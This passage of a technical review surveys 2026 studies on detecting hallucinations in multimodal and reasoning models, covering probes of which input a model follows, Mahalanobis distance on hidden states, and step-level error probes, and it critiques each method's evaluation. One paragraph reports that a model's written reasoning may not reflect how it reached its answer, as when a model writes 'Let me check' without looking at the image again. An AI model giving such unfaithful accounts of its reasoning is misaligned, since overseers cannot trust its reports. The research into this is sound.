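An intervention gives better evidence that the picture interferes with the sound. When Selvakumar and colleagues stopped the caption from attending to the video in the later layers, the model described the mismatched sounds better. In the original clips, blocking attention to the audio hardly affected the descriptions of sound. The researchers take this to mean that the model inferred the sounds from the picture. Another possible explanation is that the question tokens collected information about the sound, as they do for images, and passed it to the caption.

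### A probe for which input the model follows

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, studied omni-modal models, which accept text, images and audio. They built examples with contradictory inputs. For instance, the text might describe a squawking bird while the image shows a guitar and the recording is of a train. The model had to choose which of three options, each matching one input, best described the example.

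Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases. The other two chose the text slightly more often. No model chose the audio in more than 21% of cases.

The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer of six open models to predict which input the model would follow. The probe reads the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. Its training labels are the probabilities that the model gives the three options, so it needs no labels for hallucination. Accuracy stayed fairly close to chance in the first 30% of layers, rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the depth, and fell again after 80%. The highest accuracy was about 90%, in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

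The late decline may occur because the researchers shuffled the options. The last layer determines which option the model chooses, so it may mainly represent the choice of "B". A probe can't determine from that choice alone whether "B" matched the image or the recording. An earlier layer may represent the content of the chosen option in a way that makes a mismatch easier to detect.

Yan and colleagues then used the probe to detect hallucinations. They added up its probabilities for the inputs that could mislead the model and treated a high total as a warning. AVHBench tests whether video misleads a model about sound and whether sound misleads it about video, while AHa-Bench tests whether text misleads it about sound. The table gives the AUROC.

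| Test | Input with the evidence | Inputs that may mislead | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Image | Text | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| AVHBench, questions about sound | Audio | Video, text | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| AVHBench, questions about video | Video | Audio, text | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| AHa-Bench | Audio | Text | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On POPE, the AUPRC was 0.51 to 0.83, compared with a chance level of 0.02 to 0.08. The researchers didn't train the probe on any of these benchmarks and chose its layer by how well it predicted preference, so the results don't come from tuning on the test data.

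Yan and colleagues tested only questions whose correct answer was "no", so every "yes" was a hallucination and the probe only had to predict whether the model would say "yes". A rule that flagged every "yes" would have had a perfect AUROC without using any hidden states. The study's two baselines, random scores and a probe on the first layer, are too weak to reveal this problem.

In real use, a detector has to separate wrong "yes" answers from correct ones. The question "Is there a dog in the image?" mentions a dog whether or not one is there, so a "yes" always agrees with the text. If the probe mainly detects agreement with the text, it might flag correct and incorrect "yes" answers alike. Yan and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two. They also say that modality preference causes hallucinations, but their evidence is a correlation between the probe's score and wrong answers.

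### How unusual is a hidden state?

Multimodal reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried to find the layers at which a hallucinated word in such a chain departs from the image. They collected hidden states from correct, grounded examples and calculated the mean μ and the covariance Σ at each layer. The covariance describes how much the states vary in each direction. They then scored a new state h by its Mahalanobis distance:

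D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (h − μ)

(Strictly, this is the squared distance.) Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the grounded ones are centred on (0, 0). The coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 respectively. If λ is close to zero, the state (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, while (0, 1) scores 1²/0.25 = 4. The second state is nearer the centre but more unusual, because grounded states rarely lie that far out along the second coordinate.

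The choice of λ can matter a lot. If the grounded examples don't vary in some direction, the formula divides by λ alone, so a shift of 1 in that direction scores 100 when λ is 0.01 but only 1 when λ is 1. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so there will be many such directions unless there are also thousands of grounded examples.

Qian and colleagues plotted the distance from grounded examples for two words, the correct "Town" and the hallucinated "Sea", with the same image and preceding text. The distances were similar in the early layers, but "Sea" was further away after layer 11 and remained so through layer 20. They conclude that the model fails to connect its text to the image in these middle layers.

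One pair of words can't show whether the distance works as a detector, and the study reports no AUROC for it. With the same image and preceding text, the hidden state just before the word is also identical in both cases, so the curves can differ only because the model has already taken "Town" or "Sea" as input. The gap may therefore reflect a difference between the two words, regardless of what the image shows. Comparing "Sea" in a photograph of the sea with "Sea" as a hallucination would avoid this problem. Many such pairs would show whether the distance detects hallucinations.

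Other measurements in the study also point to layers 11 to 20, where the model attended less to the image, and in a more scattered way, when it produced hallucinated words. Qian and colleagues used this finding to train a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewarding it for attending to the image in those layers when it was uncertain about the next word. Its accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, was 71.7%, compared with 69.7% when they rewarded only correct answers. This suggests that the attention reward helps, but they did not test it in other layers.

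The study also links errors to words such as "however" and "therefore", where the model is often uncertain how to continue. It reports that hallucinations were three times as common around these words as in ordinary description, and that over 70% of errors came immediately after uncertain transitions. If both figures use the same definition, at least 44% of the text must lie near such words (3 × 0.44 / (3 × 0.44 + 0.56) ≈ 0.7), which makes the transitions a fairly loose guide to where an error will occur.

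### Can the written reasoning serve as a signal?

Written reasoning falls between an intermediate signal and an output signal. It comes before the answer, but every word in it has passed through the output layer. A user can read it without access to the model's weights if the developer shows it.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found that a model's reasoning helps to predict errors in its answer. They had reasoning models describe 300 COCO images and used CHAIR to check the reasoning and the final caption separately for hallucinated objects. Most captions contained a hallucinated object if the reasoning did, and almost none did otherwise.

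A hallucination in the reasoning may lead to one in the caption, because the model reads its own reasoning before it answers. But a cluttered photograph could also cause both errors independently, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct. The researchers also trained models to prefer corrected reasoning. For one model, Orsta-R1, the full method reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 40.7% to 35.3%. Without the part of the training that targets only the reasoning, the share was 37.3%, a difference of only six captions.

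A detector can use the reasoning as a warning only if it can find the hallucinations in it. CHAIR finds them using a list of what is in the photograph, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. The detector could instead ask the model about each object in the reasoning. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* that invented content appears mainly in steps where the model makes associations, so a detector could check those steps first.

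The text also leaves out much of what the hidden states contain, such as how close the model came to choosing another word. *HIVE* (2026) notes, based on research on text-only models, that the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a model wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image stayed low. When they prompted models to reconsider, the models corrected only 8 of 72 errors. A phrase that suggests checking is therefore poor evidence that the model has used the image again.

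Low attention to the image needs careful interpretation in reasoning models too. Fang and colleagues and Qian and colleagues report that these models attend less to the image than models that answer directly. Some of that difference could come from text length alone, because even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the image a smaller share as the text grows.

### Finding the first wrong step

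For text-only models, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to follow errors as the reasoning unfolds. They treated each sentence as a step and averaged its hidden states, giving token j of L a weight proportional to

exp((j − 1) / (L − 1))

The average gives the last token about 2.7 times as much weight as the first, because the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. One probe uses this average to predict whether the current step introduces an error. A second probe uses the average and the first probe's score to predict whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Their predictions can differ, since a correct step may follow from an earlier mistake.

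On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93. Averaging the hidden states of all steps so far gave a lower AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90, probably because each new step has less effect on the average as the text grows. The middle layers worked best, but the differences between layers were small.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe's AUROC was about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning and 0.82 in the last third. The probe still worked within each third, so its score can't come only from errors being more common later. The second probe, which predicted whether the final answer was wrong, did worse on this model, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was right 78% of the time, but always predicting a wrong answer would have been right about 73% of the time.

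The labels may also make detection look easier than it is. Claude 4.5 labelled the steps using guidance about whether the final answer was correct. If it judged steps more harshly when they led to a wrong answer, a probe could score well partly by recognising difficult questions.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first reasoning error by following the path that hidden states take from one step to the next. Their features include the size of each move and how sharply the path changes direction. They train two detectors, a teacher and a student. The teacher uses the true labels, even at test time, to centre each path on the average of its correct steps. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from hidden states alone.

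The teacher worked across models and datasets, while the student did well on familiar data but failed when the model or dataset changed. The teacher's success is weak evidence of a general signal, because centring on the correct steps reveals some information about the labels. Suppose every hidden state is random noise with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and five steps are labelled correct. The average squared distance from the mean of those five steps is 0.8 per coordinate for each of them and 1.2 for any other step, because the five were used to calculate the mean. The method later reduces the number of dimensions, which makes this difference harder to detect but doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the labels.

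Neither group tested its method on images, where a false step may fit the reasoning around it. For example, a model might write that the room has a sofa, that a dog is lying on it, and that the owner probably keeps pets, when the image shows no dog. Each step follows naturally from the one before, so the hidden states might not change abruptly at "dog". A detector for such errors would have to compare each step with the image as well as with the previous steps.
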